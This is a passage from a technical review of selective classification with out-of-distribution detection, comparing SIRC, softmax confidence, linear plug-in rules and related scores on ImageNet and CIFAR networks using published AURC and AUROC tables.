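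On the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the linear rule with POSCOD beat SIRC with POSCOD in eight of twelve tests and tied in two. It lost the other two, which used one CIFAR dataset as the OOD data for the other. In the test with CIFAR-10 as the known classes, it scored 8.93%, worse than SIRC at 6.02% and MSP alone at 6.70%. When the ratio is poorly estimated, a rule with the theoretically ideal shape can therefore do worse than one that ignores novelty.

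### What happens with crude novelty scores

Franc and colleagues also ran both rules with ordinary feature scores on the same ResNet-50. These are the results with default settings, on the same measure.

| Secondary score | Rule | SSB-Hard | NINCO | iNaturalist | Textures | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 norm | Linear | 32.11 | 35.87 | 39.01 | 28.20 | 32.67 |
| L1 norm | SIRC | 17.21 | 13.54 | 9.50 | 11.90 | 10.96 |
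| Residual | Linear | 27.47 | 21.46 | 18.50 | 9.43 | 17.02 |
| Residual | SIRC | 17.50 | 13.43 | 9.20 | 9.54 | 10.62 |

The linear rule fails badly because the formula for c assumes that the secondary score is a density ratio. The L1 norm is on a very different scale and dominates the softmax term, so the sum is barely better than the norm alone, which scores 32.27% on SSB-Hard. SIRC stays close to MSP. On iNaturalist, where the norm's AUROC for novelty is 46.6%, worse than chance, adding the norm through SIRC raises the risk only from 9.27% to 9.50%.

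Much of this contrast again comes from the settings. With both rules tuned on the test images, SIRC beats the linear rule in all ten comparisons, but by at most 0.43 points. SIRC's main advantage with crude scores is that its default settings do little harm, since they adapt to the scale of S₂.

With stronger detectors, the linear rule can beat SIRC even at default settings. One such detector is ASH, which reshapes the network's activations before scoring an input. Combined with ASH, the linear rule did better than SIRC on textures (6.95% against 10.62%) but worse on SSB-Hard and NINCO. ASH alone scored 7.03% on textures, so it accounted for nearly all of the linear rule's result there. Franc and colleagues accordingly limit their claim that the linear rule is superior to cases with reasonable estimates of r and g, and do not extend it to current OOD scores.

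### A plug-in rule for off-the-shelf scores

Narasimhan and colleagues did try to use the linear form with existing scores. Their plug-in rule rejects an input when

w₁(1 − MSP) + w₂/S₂ > t

The secondary score S₂ serves as an estimate of the ID density divided by the OOD density, so its reciprocal replaces g. The penalties, the share of ID inputs and one tuning parameter determine w₁, w₂ and t. Narasimhan and colleagues also prove a bound on the extra loss from using estimates instead of the true quantities. The bound grows with the errors in the estimated class probabilities and density ratio, so it is weak when S₂ approximates the ratio poorly.

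The comparison between the rule and SIRC used the same L1 norm and residual scores for both. Half of the test inputs were OOD, and accepting an OOD input counted three times as much as accepting a misclassified ID input. The measure was the area under the curve of this weighted risk against the share of inputs rejected, where lower is better.

On a ResNet-56 trained on CIFAR-100, the plug-in rule did better. Its average over six OOD datasets was 0.285 with the norm and 0.283 with the residual, against 0.326 and 0.319 for SIRC. Results on ImageNet, with a pretrained Big Transfer ResNet-101, were much less even:

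| OOD images | MSP | SIRC, norm | Plug-in, norm | SIRC, residual | Plug-in, residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 0.227 | 0.222 | 0.261 | 0.211 | 0.191 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.234 | 0.229 | 0.257 | 0.198 | 0.170 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.241 | 0.248 | 0.337 | 0.178 | 0.145 |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.218 | 0.220 | 0.283 | 0.161 | 0.149 |
| iNaturalist | 0.195 | 0.196 | 0.219 | 0.175 | 0.162 |
| Textures | 0.220 | 0.226 | 0.270 | 0.219 | 0.252 |
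| OpenImage-O | 0.203 | 0.200 | 0.222 | 0.201 | 0.215 |
| ImageNet-O | 0.325 | 0.313 | 0.333 | 0.327 | 0.378 |

With the residual, the plug-in rule does better than SIRC on five datasets and worse on three, and its average of 0.208 is almost the same as SIRC's 0.209. With the norm, it does worse than both SIRC and MSP on all eight. The plug-in rule gains more than SIRC when the secondary score is good and loses more when it is bad, as we would expect from the algebra.

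Narasimhan and colleagues also trained a version that, like POSCOD, learns the ratio from an unlabelled mix. On CIFAR-100, it averaged 0.21 when 10% of the mix was OOD images and the test used the same kind of OOD images. But the learned ratio did not always carry over to other kinds of novelty. When the OOD training images came from a general photo collection, the risk on pictures of house numbers was 0.289 or 0.315, depending on the collection. SIRC with the residual scored 0.258 without using any OOD images. POSCOD's published experiments do not test this mismatch, because the unlabelled OOD images came from the same dataset as the test images.

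### ID data cannot settle the choice

Without a deployment sample, a practitioner has only ID data. Franc and colleagues proved that no algorithm that learns from ID data alone, however much it has, can guarantee a nearly optimal choice from a set of candidate rules for every pair of ID and OOD distributions. This holds for any set with at least two rules that differ in which inputs they accept.

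This is because ID data don't depend on which novel inputs arrive later. Nobody can tell from the pet classifier's training photographs whether it will be given cars or foxes, and the best rule for rejecting cars may accept many foxes.

SIRC's default a and b therefore cannot be close to the best settings for every kind of novelty. The same limit applies to the plug-in rule when its novelty score comes from ID data alone. The proof concerns guarantees across all distributions, so either method may still work well on the novelty that a particular system encounters.

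### Is a weighted sum of optimal scores optimal?

*Know When to Abstain*, by Heng and Soh, gives a different argument for sums, based on the Neyman–Pearson lemma. According to this lemma, the best way to separate two groups is to rank inputs by L, the ratio of the groups' densities. Here the groups are the inputs that the classifier labels correctly and those that it labels wrongly, including OOD inputs. A score is optimal if it ranks inputs in the same order as L.

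Heng and Soh's own lemma concerns two scores, s₁ and s₂, each optimal for its own pair of densities. It states that s₁ + w·s₂ is optimal for a third pair, in which each density is proportional to a product:

p₁(x) · p₂(x)ʷ

If both scores were optimal for the real data, they would rank every input identically, and combining them would not change the ranking. The lemma is therefore useful only when the scores are optimal for different densities. In that case, the sum is optimal for the real data only if the real densities have this product form. They do if, for example, the scores use separate evidence that is independent within each group, and w = 1. A softmax score and a distance computed from the same feature vector are not guaranteed to meet these conditions.

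The lemma also allows any weight, including a negative one. If s₁ and s₂ are the same score and w = −1, the sum is zero for every input, and it is still "optimal" only for densities that make correct and wrong predictions indistinguishable. The lemma therefore doesn't help in choosing w. Heng and Soh choose it mainly to balance the magnitudes of the two scores, and their values range from 0.05 to 10,000.

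The scale of each score also matters. The proof replaces each score with the logarithm of its ratio, which preserves that score's own ranking but can change the ranking of the sum. Suppose input A has ratios of 100 and 1 under the two scores, and input B has ratios of 10 and 8. Adding the logarithms with equal weights ranks A higher, because 100 × 1 is more than 10 × 8. But when correct and wrong predictions are equally common, a calibrated MSP has the form L/(1 + L), where L is the ratio. If both scores take that form, the sums are 1.49 for A and 1.80 for B, so B ranks higher.

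For SCOD there is a more specific difficulty, because the wrongly labelled group contains two kinds of input. If α is the share of ID inputs, the density of wrong predictions divided by that of correct ones is proportional to

(r + ((1 − α)/α)·g) / (1 − r)

This ratio adds the two failures together, and the sum does not generally factor into one term for each score. Setting a threshold on the ratio gives a straight line in r and g, as in the theorem of Franc and colleagues, but the slope now depends on the threshold. The ratio does factor when g is proportional to r·h, which is also the condition under which SIRC has the ideal shape. The lemma therefore supports SIRC, whose logarithmic form is also a sum, about as much as it supports a plain weighted sum. Heng and Soh use their assumptions to clarify the structure of a good rule and do not require real data to meet them, so the support for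 their sums comes from experiments.

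## How much does SIRC gain on novel inputs, and what does it cost on ordinary errors?

Xia and Bouganis compared SIRC with softmax scores alone when they introduced it in 2022, and again in 2024 with more scores and more data. On their networks, SIRC caught more novel inputs and detected ID errors almost as well, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the kind of novelty.

### How the tests worked

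Xia and Bouganis trained three convolutional networks, ResNet-50, MobileNetV2 and DenseNet-121, on the 200 classes of ImageNet-200. They trained each network five times with different random seeds and averaged the results. ResNet-50 mislabelled 19.0% of the 10,000 in-distribution test images, MobileNetV2 21.4% and DenseNet-121 17.2%. They ran SIRC with its default settings.

The OOD images came from ten datasets. Xia and Bouganis left out several datasets from earlier benchmarks because they found pictures of known classes in them. Their OOD averages give every dataset the same weight, although the sizes range from 2,000 images for ImageNet-O to 17,632 for OpenImage-O. The 12,312 colonoscopy frames come from only 30 videos, so many of them must look alike. (The 2022 averages differ slightly because that version had no satellite images.)

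This table gives the AUROC for ResNet-50, in percent. Only correctly classified ID images should pass.

| Score | ID errors | OOD images, average |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.41 | 91.50 |
| Negative entropy | 90.07 | 92.33 |
| SIRC (MSP, residual) | 90.43 | 92.94 |
| SIRC (entropy, residual) | 90.13 | 93.76 |
| Energy | 82.05 | 92.70 |
| ViM | 80.62 | 92.87 |

### Entropy and the residual each add something

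SIRC with entropy and the residual beats MSP by 2.26 points on OOD images. Replacing MSP with entropy accounts for 0.83 points of that gain, and combining entropy with the residual adds the other 1.43. The split is nearly the same if the residual comes first, adding 1.44 points to MSP before the switch to entropy adds 0.82.

The pattern is similar at the threshold that keeps 95% of correct predictions, where MSP accepts 41.3% of OOD images, entropy 36.1%, and entropy with the residual 28.4%.

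SIRC with entropy and the residual detects ID errors slightly less well than MSP because of entropy, not the residual. Entropy's AUROC on ID errors is 0.34 points below MSP's, and adding the residual recovers 0.06 points, well within the variation between training runs. At the 95% threshold, entropy accepts 54.1% of ID errors and MSP accepts 52.1%. Keeping MSP as the primary score avoids this loss. SIRC with MSP and the residual accepts 52.1% of ID errors, the same as MSP alone, and only 33.6% of OOD images.

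A third primary score, equivalent to the method DOCTOR, is the length of the vector of softmax probabilities, √Σπₖ², which is 1 when one class has all the probability and smaller when several classes share it. With the residual as the secondary score, it accepts 51.8% of ID errors and 30.3% of OOD images. On ResNet-50 at this threshold, it therefore has most of entropy's advantage on OOD images without entropy's increase in accepted ID errors.

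On all three networks, adding one secondary score lowered the AUROC on ID errors by less than 0.2 points. The choice of primary score mattered more. On MobileNetV2, switching from MSP to entropy lowered that AUROC by 0.62 points and let through 3.4 more of every 100 ID errors.

No secondary score consistently improved the detection of ID errors either. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, offer a reason from newer networks: MSP already captures most of what feature distances measure about class separation, so adding the distances to MSP helps little.

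### How many failures must be novel?

A rule that is worse than MSP on ID errors and better on OOD inputs can still be better overall if enough of the failures are novel. Let ρ be the share of OOD inputs among all inputs that should be rejected. The AUROC for separating correct predictions from both kinds of failure together is then a weighted average:

A = (1 − ρ) · A(ID errors) + ρ · A(OOD)

The rule draws level with MSP when its loss on ID errors, weighted by 1 − ρ, equals its gain on OOD inputs, weighted by ρ. Solving for ρ gives the break-even share:

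ρ* = loss / (loss + gain)

On ResNet-50, ViM loses 90.41 − 80.62 = 9.79 points on ID errors and gains 92.87 − 91.50 = 1.37 on OOD images:

ρ* = 9.79 / (9.79 + 1.37) = 0.88

SIRC with entropy and the residual loses 0.28 points and gains 2.26:

ρ* = 0.28 / (0.28 + 2.26) = 0.11

ViM therefore outperforms MSP only when OOD inputs make up more than 88% of all failures, while SIRC does so above 11%. These thresholds correspond to OOD inputs making up about 58% and 2.3% of all incoming images, because ResNet-50 mislabels 19% of ID images but fails on every OOD image.

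The same calculation for all three networks gives these break-even shares of failures:

| Score | ResNet-50 | MobileNetV2 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative entropy | 29% | 42% | 25% |
| Energy | 87% | 95% | never |
| ViM | 88% | never | never |
| SIRC (MSP, residual) | 0% | 0% | 8% |
| SIRC (entropy, residual) | 11% | 31% | 17% |

"Never" means the score is worse than MSP on both kinds of failure, and 0% means it is at least as good on both. ViM's 88% is its best result, because on the other two networks it is worse than MSP whatever the share of OOD inputs.

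SIRC's break-even shares are rough because they depend on small losses. On ResNet-50, the loss is 0.28 points, while two standard deviations across training runs is 0.3 points for MSP and 0.4 for SIRC. Both scores use the same five networks, so some of that variation cancels when we compare them, but a different set of runs could easily change the 11% break-even share.

### From ranking to cost

AUROC does not measure the loss a deployed system would incur, because it averages over all thresholds and the system uses only one. It also ignores any difference in penalty between an accepted ID error and an accepted OOD input.

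To estimate the practical consequences more closely, suppose ResNet-50 receives 1,000 ID images and mislabels 190 of them. The threshold keeps 95% of the correct predictions, and the published acceptance rates determine how many failures it also accepts. The last two columns add OOD images with the average mix of the ten datasets.

| Score | Failures accepted, no OOD images | With 100 OOD images | With 1,000 OOD images |
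|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 99 | 140 | 512 |
| Negative entropy | 103 | 139 | 463 |
| Energy | 133 | 165 | 459 |
| ViM | 148 | 184 | 505 |
| SIRC (entropy, residual) | 103 | 131 | 387 |

With 100 OOD images, SIRC accepts 3.6 more ID errors than MSP and 12.9 fewer OOD images. Its total penalty is therefore lower unless an accepted ID error is penalized more than 3.6 times as heavily as an accepted OOD image. ViM accepts 49 more ID errors and 5.7 fewer OOD images, so its total penalty is lower only if an accepted OOD image is penalized almost nine times as heavily as an accepted ID error.

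Xia and Bouganis measured selective risk, the average penalty over accepted inputs. They varied α, the share of ID inputs, by pooling the OOD datasets and drawing samples of different sizes, while keeping β, the penalty for an accepted ID error, at 0.5. They then varied β with α fixed at 0.5. They recorded the risk at the 95% threshold and the area under the curve of risk against the share of correct predictions accepted.

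MSP had the lowest risk when α or β was close to 1. As either fell, the other scores improved relative to MSP, and some had lower risk. SIRC with entropy and the residual beat MSP over the widest range of settings and did worse only near the extreme where ID errors dominate. Energy and ViM were often worse than MSP over most of the range.

The kind of novelty changed the result as much as α and β did. Xia and Bouganis split the OOD datasets by eye into a "close" group of natural photographs and a "far" group that included textures, medical images and noise. Energy and ViM clearly beat MSP on the far group once there were enough OOD images, but they were worse than MSP on the close group at every setting.

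MSP wins at high α because nearly all failures are then ID errors, and better detection of rare OOD inputs cannot make up for even slightly worse detection of ID errors. At high β, part of MSP's advantage comes from how selective risk is defined. With β = 1, an accepted OOD image has no penalty but still counts in the average, so accepting more of them lowers the risk. In the example with 1,000 OOD images, SIRC accepts only 4% more ID errors than MSP, but its risk is 15% higher (0.089 against 0.077), mainly because MSP accepts 413 of these penalty-free images and SIRC only 284.

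These risk curves use mixtures of ID and OOD data, which partly addresses Li and colleagues' objection that SIRC's evaluation treats the two separately. The objection holds for the AUROC tables.

### Most of the gain comes from a few kinds of image

The next table gives the percentage of OOD images that ResNet-50 accepts at the 95% threshold. Entropy is the primary score throughout. SIRC+ uses all three secondary scores.

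| Images | Entropy alone | SIRC, L1 norm | SIRC, residual | SIRC, nearest neighbours | SIRC+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes close to the known ones | 58.5 | 58.5 | 58.9 | 58.6 | 59.7 |
| Everyday objects | 37.2 | 36.1 | 36.8 | 34.7 | 34.1 |
| Varied photographs | 40.1 | 37.8 | 36.4 | 36.6 | 33.0 |
| Wild species (iNaturalist) | 28.0 | 25.1 | 28.5 | 26.9 | 24.9 |
| Textures | 30.8 | 27.4 | 15.7 | 16.9 | 10.9 |
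| Satellite images | 16.4 | 14.7 | 13.7 | 11.4 | 9.6 |
| Colonoscopy video frames | 17.6 | 16.9 | 18.1 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| Microscope images of colorectal cancer | 23.4 | 18.7 | 20.4 | 13.7 | 10.6 |
| Random noise | 51.6 | 45.8 | 4.9 | 17.5 | 1.6 |
| Images chosen to fool a ResNet | 57.0 | 56.3 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 47.8 |
| OOD average | 36.1 | 33.7 | 28.4 | 28.3 | 24.7 |
| ID errors | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.0 | 54.2 | 55.0 |

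Random noise images account for about 60% of the residual's average gain. Xia and Bouganis generated them from random pixel values, with varying resolution and contrast, and few deployed classifiers will receive many inputs like them. Without these images, adding the residual lowers the average acceptance rate by 3.3 points instead of 7.6, while adding the nearest-neighbour distance lowers it by 4.8. The nearest-neighbour distance is therefore the better choice for someone who expects photographs and not noise, although the two scores perform about equally when the average includes noise.

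The L1 norm helps least on average, but it is the best single secondary score on iNaturalist. No secondary score is best on every dataset, so a practitioner who doesn't know what kind of novel inputs to expect can't safely choose just one.

None of the scores helps on Near-ImageNet-200, whose classes are close to the known ones, and Xia and Bouganis conclude that softmax scores work best for this kind of novelty. Li and colleagues later found the same divide on a different benchmark, where OOD scores improved MSP greatly on distant novelty but little on close novelty.

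The residual fails on iNaturalist and on colonoscopy frames, where novel images usually have shorter residuals than correctly classified ones. Adding the residual through SIRC raises the acceptance rate by only 0.5 points on iNaturalist and 0.6 on colonoscopy frames, whereas adding it to energy, as ViM does, raises it by 25 and 30 points.

SIRC can benefit from a secondary score that does worse than chance on average. On MobileNetV2, the residual's average AUROC on OOD images is only 40.4%, yet adding it to entropy lowers the average acceptance rate from 34.6% to 33.0%. The rate falls most on textures, from 29.8% to 22.7%, and rises only on iNaturalist and colonoscopy frames, by about 1.5 and 0.4 points. It also falls on some datasets where the residual alone does worse than chance, such as the varied photographs (from 46.1% to 43.9%). This is probably because SIRC penalises the few images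 with very large residuals and largely ignores the residual for the rest.

### What SIRC+ adds

On ResNet-50, SIRC+ accepts fewer OOD images than any single-score version on eight of the ten datasets. The exceptions are colonoscopy frames, where the nearest-neighbour distance alone does slightly better, and the classes close to the known ones, where SIRC+ is the worst of the five scores. On average, SIRC+ accepts 24.7% of OOD images, compared with 28.3% for the best single-score version.

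SIRC+ also accepts 0.9 more of every 100 ID errors than entropy alone. The increase is larger on DenseNet-121, where the share of ID errors accepted rises from 53.4% to 55.4%. On that network, the norm, the residual and the nearest-neighbour distance raise the share by 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5 points when each is used on its own, so their effects roughly add up, as Xia and Bouganis expected.

On DenseNet-121, whether the extra scores are worthwhile depends on how common OOD images are. Compared with SIRC using only the nearest-neighbour distance, SIRC+ accepts 1.6 more of every 100 ID errors and 2.7 fewer of every 100 OOD images. The network makes 172 errors per 1,000 ID images, so SIRC+ accepts about 2.7 more errors per 1,000 ID images. If accepting an ID error is as bad as accepting an OOD image, the gain and loss cancel out at about one OOD image for every ten ID images. Xia and Bouganis advise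 practitioners to check the effect on ID errors with validation data before choosing a version.

Using MSP as the primary score limits how many ID errors and OOD images SIRC accepts. On ResNet-50, SIRC+ with MSP accepts 52.8% of ID errors and 27.8% of OOD images, fewer of both than SIRC with entropy and the residual, the version that Xia and Bouganis used in their main risk comparisons.

### Pretrained networks with 1,000 classes

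Xia and Bouganis also tested two pretrained networks, the Big Transfer ResNetV2-101 and a DenseNet-121 from PyTorch, both trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. They excluded Near-ImageNet-200 and the everyday objects because those datasets overlap with the 1,000 classes, which left eight OOD datasets. Each network is a single trained model, so these results don't measure variation between runs. The table shows acceptance rates at the 95% threshold, in percent.

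| Score | ResNetV2-101, ID errors | ResNetV2-101, OOD | DenseNet-121, ID errors | DenseNet-121, OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 61.9 | 38.8 | 62.7 | 34.5 |
| Negative entropy | 69.1 | 38.2 | 66.8 | 28.0 |
| SIRC (MSP, residual) | 62.4 | 22.8 | 63.3 | 29.6 |
| SIRC (entropy, residual) | 68.9 | 23.0 | 67.9 | 24.2 |
| SIRC+ (MSP) | 64.5 | 20.2 | 64.7 | 23.9 |
| SIRC+ (entropy) | 70.4 | 20.7 | 68.9 | 20.8 |
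| ViM | 86.9 | 22.5 | 88.5 | 44.5 |

Entropy is a poor choice of primary score on ResNetV2-101 because it accepts 7.2 more of every 100 ID errors than MSP does and hardly any fewer OOD images. By AUROC, the break-even share for SIRC with entropy and the residual rises to 40% of failures, compared with 11% on the ResNet-50 with 200 classes. SIRC with MSP and the residual avoids most of this problem. It accepts about as many OOD images as ViM and 24.5 fewer of every 100 ID errors.

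On the pretrained DenseNet-121, entropy does reduce the number of OOD images accepted, so the choice involves a trade-off. When the residual fails on this network, it harms ViM much more than SIRC. On colonoscopy frames, adding the residual to MSP through SIRC raises the acceptance rate from 17.1% to 19.7%. ViM accepts 89.2% of the same frames, while energy without the residual accepts 11.2%.

SIRC gives the novelty score little influence when softmax confidence is high, so it rejects few of the images in ImageNet-O, which were chosen to fool a ResNet. The pretrained DenseNet-121 is almost as confident about these images as about its correct predictions, and MSP accepts 93.6% of them. The nearest-neighbour distance alone accepts 66.0%, but SIRC with MSP and that same distance accepts 89.4%. Adding more secondary scores, as SIRC+ with MSP does, lowers this only to 85.8%.

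## When does blending make the detection of ordinary errors worse?

On the networks that Xia and Bouganis tested, SIRC detected ID errors almost as well as softmax confidence alone. Other groups have since tested it on other networks, and their results range from a small gain to a ranking worse than random. Some of the largest losses occurred on ordinary test images, with no novel classes and no change in how the images look.

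### Losses without any shift

In *Know When to Abstain*, Heng and Soh compared SIRC with MSP on CLIP (an image-text model), ResNet-50, EVA (a large vision transformer trained on labelled images) and DistilBERT (which predicts ratings from the text of Amazon reviews). SIRC used its default settings and combined MSP with the L1 norm.

AURC depends partly on how many mistakes the classifier makes, so Heng and Soh also report a normalised version:

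NAURC = (AURC − AURC\*) / (R − AURC\*)

Here R is the classifier's error rate, and AURC\* is the lowest AURC any score could reach with that classifier. A perfect ranking gives 0 and a random one about 1. The table shows AURC times 100, and lower is better in every column. The averages include test sets with covariate shift, such as sketches and corrupted photographs.

| Test | MSP, AURC | SIRC, AURC | MSP, NAURC | SIRC, NAURC |
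|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ImageNet | 9.08 | 16.3 | 0.542 | 1.04 |
| CLIP, average of 7 test sets | 8.43 | 14.8 | 0.387 | 0.819 |
| EVA, ImageNet | 3.32 | 3.68 | 0.256 | 0.290 |
| EVA, average of 4 test sets | 5.43 | 5.87 | 0.264 | 0.295 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 9.67 | 18.9 | 0.248 | 0.648 |
| ResNet-50, average of 4 test sets | 16.5 | 31.3 | 0.226 | 0.718 |
| DistilBERT, Amazon reviews | 12.2 | 12.3 | 0.368 | 0.370 |
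| DistilBERT, shifted reviews | 13.9 | 14.0 | 0.401 | 0.403 |

With CLIP on plain ImageNet, SIRC ranks predictions slightly worse than random. The loss is also large with ResNet-50, so the problem is not limited to CLIP or to transformers. The loss is small with EVA, and on the reviews the two scores perform almost equally.

### Results from two other groups

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, also tested SIRC on EVA and on three other strong ImageNet networks. They compared it with a score of their own choosing, the logit gap, which is the largest logit minus the second largest:

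gap = v₍₁₎ − v₍₂₎

In 1989, a handwriting recogniser used the same quantity to reject doubtful digits. The table gives AURC times 100 for ImageNet alone, ImageNet with corrupted copies of its images, and ImageNet with OpenImage-O photographs of novel classes.

| Network | Score | ImageNet | With corrupted images | With novel classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA | MSP | 3.38 | 5.93 | 12.6 |
| EVA | SIRC | 3.36 | 5.83 | 13.7 |
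| EVA | Logit gap | 2.39 | 4.77 | 11.7 |
| ConvNext | MSP | 3.66 | 8.70 | 11.4 |
| ConvNext | SIRC | 3.59 | 8.60 | 11.5 |
| ConvNext | Logit gap | 3.02 | 8.20 | 11.8 |
| ResNext | MSP | 4.11 | 10.3 | 12.9 |
| ResNext | SIRC | 3.94 | 9.99 | 13.1 |
| ResNext | Logit gap | 3.17 | 9.38 | 12.8 |
| VOLO | MSP | 3.72 | 9.59 | 12.7 |
| VOLO | SIRC | 3.74 | 9.56 | 12.9 |
| VOLO | Logit gap | 3.44 | 9.72 | 13.3 |

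SIRC matches or slightly beats MSP on ordinary errors here, except on VOLO, where it is worse by 0.02. On EVA, Heng and Soh found a loss of 0.36, while Liang and colleagues found a gain of 0.02. The two groups set SIRC up differently. Liang and colleagues fitted its parameters to a random sample of 5,000 ImageNet test images and did not name the secondary score.

SIRC does worse than MSP on all four networks when the test includes novel classes, the situation it was designed for. The loss is 1.1 points on EVA and 0.1 or 0.2 on the others. The secondary score must therefore have lowered the scores of too many correct predictions relative to those of novel images.

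Li and colleagues, who compared CutMix with standard training, tested SIRC on mixtures of ID and OOD images, using a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and a DeiT-B transformer trained on ImageNet. The table gives AURC times 1,000, first with near-OOD images, whose classes resemble the known ones, and then with far-OOD images, such as textures. "Plug-in" is the linear rule from Narasimhan and colleagues.

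| Score | ResNet-18, near | ResNet-18, far | DeiT-B, near | DeiT-B, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 202.6 | 368.1 | 241.4 | 98.2 |
| SIRC (MSP, L1 norm) | 199.2 | 355.0 | 244.9 | 102.5 |
| SIRC (MSP, residual) | 198.9 | 354.7 | 245.2 | 102.9 |
| SIRC (entropy, L1 norm) | 198.5 | 349.5 | 264.1 | 118.8 |
| SIRC (entropy, residual) | 198.7 | 349.7 | 267.7 | 118.8 |
| Plug-in, L1 norm | 202.6 | 368.1 | 244.5 | 102.0 |
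| Plug-in, residual | 199.3 | 357.4 | 245.5 | 102.6 |
| Energy | 205.8 | 345.8 | 355.9 | 214.4 |
| ViM | 270.5 | 359.4 | 299.9 | 139.8 |

On ResNet-18, every version of SIRC beats MSP. With the residual, the plug-in rule does nearly as well as SIRC, but with the norm it is no better than MSP.

On DeiT-B, every blend in the table does worse than MSP. SIRC with MSP and the residual raises AURC by 1.5% on the near set and 4.8% on the far set, while ViM raises it by 24% and 42%. Switching SIRC's primary score from MSP to entropy hurts more than the blending does, adding another 22.5 percentage points to the near-set increase. Xia and Bouganis saw the same pattern on their Big Transfer network, where entropy accepted many more ID errors.

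These figures combine ID errors with novel images, so they do not show how much of the loss comes from each. DeiT-B mislabels about 18% of ImageNet images, or roughly 9,000 in a test set of 50,000, while the near-OOD sets contain almost 55,000 images. Most of the inputs on which the classifier should abstain are therefore novel images.

The settings also differ from the defaults. Li and colleagues tuned each method to maximize AUROC on ID and OOD validation images. If that AUROC treats every ID image as one to accept, as the standard OOD benchmark does, ranking misclassified ID images highly raises it. The tuning could then select settings that make mistakes harder to catch.

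### A softmax that barely varies

SIRC's formula limits how much a typical secondary score, S₂, can change the ranking. Under the default settings, the novelty factor is 1.007 when S₂ is two standard deviations above its mean and 1.368 when it is two below. If one input's value of 1 − MSP is more than 1.36 times another's, no pair of secondary scores in that range can reverse their order. A loss as large as CLIP's therefore requires either many inputs with almost the same value of 1 − MSP or many correct predictions with S₂ far below its mean.

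CLIP's results fit the first of these. Heng and Soh compute its logits as dot products between an image vector and the text vectors for the classes. CLIP normally scales these vectors to length one, which makes each dot product a cosine, then multiplies the cosines by about 100 before applying the softmax. Without that multiplication, a softmax over 1,000 classes gives them all nearly equal probabilities.

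Suppose the top class has a cosine of 0.30 for one image and 0.25 for another, and the other 999 classes all have 0.15. The table shows the softmax factor, 1 − MSP, for each image.

| Logits | Top cosine 0.30 | Top cosine 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cosines | 0.99884 | 0.99889 |
| Cosines × 100 | 0.0003 | 0.043 |

With plain cosines, the two factors differ by less than 0.01%, but lowering S₂ from its mean by one standard deviation raises the penalty by 8%, so the L1 norm alone would determine almost every comparison. MSP by itself would still rank the images sensibly, because even tiny differences are enough to rank them.

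Two details in the published results support this explanation. On plain ImageNet, CLIP's MSP and top logit have the same AURC (9.08), as expected if the softmax denominator hardly varied, while EVA's differ (3.32 and 4.53). When Heng and Soh add the logit gap to a distance score, they balance the two terms by weighting the gap by 10 for CLIP and 0.5 for EVA, which suggests that CLIP's gaps are much smaller. They do not test the explanation, but running SIRC again with the cosines multiplied by 100 would show whether it is right.

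Flat cosines cannot explain the loss on ResNet-50, which has ordinary logits. Other feature scores also gave odd results in that test. The nearest-neighbour distance had an NAURC of 1.08 on plain ImageNet, worse than random, whereas on Xia and Bouganis's ResNet-50 it ranked mistakes below correct predictions 69% of the time. Franc and colleagues also ran SIRC with the L1 norm on a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, and its results were close to MSP's. The features, or the mean and standard deviation computed from them, probably differ between these tests, but the results do not show what the difference is.

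### Poor calibration and the scale of the logits

A softmax is calibrated if predictions with a probability of 0.9 are correct 90% of the time. Poor calibration can harm SIRC even when it leaves MSP's ranking intact, because SIRC multiplies 1 − MSP by another number.

Two inputs might have MSPs of 0.99 and 0.90, where the first has an S₂ three standard deviations below the mean and the second has an average S₂. Their SIRC penalties are 0.020 and 0.105, so SIRC ranks the first higher, as MSP does. A less confident network might give the same inputs MSPs of 0.60 and 0.50. MSP still ranks the first higher, but the penalties become 0.800 and 0.525, so SIRC now ranks the second higher.

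Real distortions can change MSP's ranking too. Liang and colleagues show that multiplying all logits by a constant can change which of two inputs has the higher MSP, even though it never changes the predicted class. For example, if input A has one serious competing class, with a logit 2 below the top one, and input B has 100, each 3 below, A's MSP is 0.88 and B's is 0.17. Multiplying the logits by 5 raises A's MSP to 0.99995 and B's to 0.99997, so B ranks first.

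As the multiplier grows, the rankings from MSP and entropy approach the ranking from the logit gap, which is the same at every scale and puts B first. If the original probabilities are accurate, that is a serious mistake, because B's prediction has only a 17% chance of being correct. Heng and Soh therefore justify the gap only when the softmax is calibrated and the classes below the top two together have very little probability.

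The gap's success on several networks suggests that softmax confidence ranks their predictions poorly, especially the most confident ones. For EVA on plain ImageNet, Liang and colleagues averaged the error rate over thresholds that accept at most 10% of the images. The average was 3.20% with MSP, 2.23% with SIRC and 0.16% with the gap. Blending reduced confident mistakes here, but correcting the confidence score reduced them far more.

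The gap is not always the best score. On camera-trap photographs of wild animals, its AURC was 10.2, against 10.0 for MSP and 9.84 for SIRC. Heng and Soh also found it slightly worse than MSP on the Amazon reviews, and worse for ResNet-50 on sketches (24.5 against 23.4). None of these comparisons measures and corrects calibration before blending, so they give only indirect evidence that poor calibration causes SIRC's losses.

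### Label smoothing and mixup

Label smoothing trains a network to be less confident. With a common setting of 0.1 and 1,000 classes, the target probability for the true class is about 0.90 instead of 1. A network that met this target exactly would never have a softmax factor below about 0.10. The secondary score would then have more influence on the ranking, which helps with confident OOD inputs but can do harm with correct predictions. The comparisons of SIRC by the three groups above do not isolate the effect of label smoothing, so this conclusion rests on the formula alone.

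Mixup trains a network on blends of two images with blended labels. Li and colleagues measured how mixup and CutMix affect MSP's ranking of ID errors. The AURC figures are again multiplied by 1,000. Since AURC also reflects accuracy, the last column gives the NAURC calculated from each result and the published accuracy.

| Network | Training | Accuracy | AURC, ID errors | NAURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
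| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Standard | 77.3% | 61.6 | 0.170 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Mixup | 78.5% | 57.2 | 0.169 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | CutMix | 77.8% | 68.7 | 0.215 |
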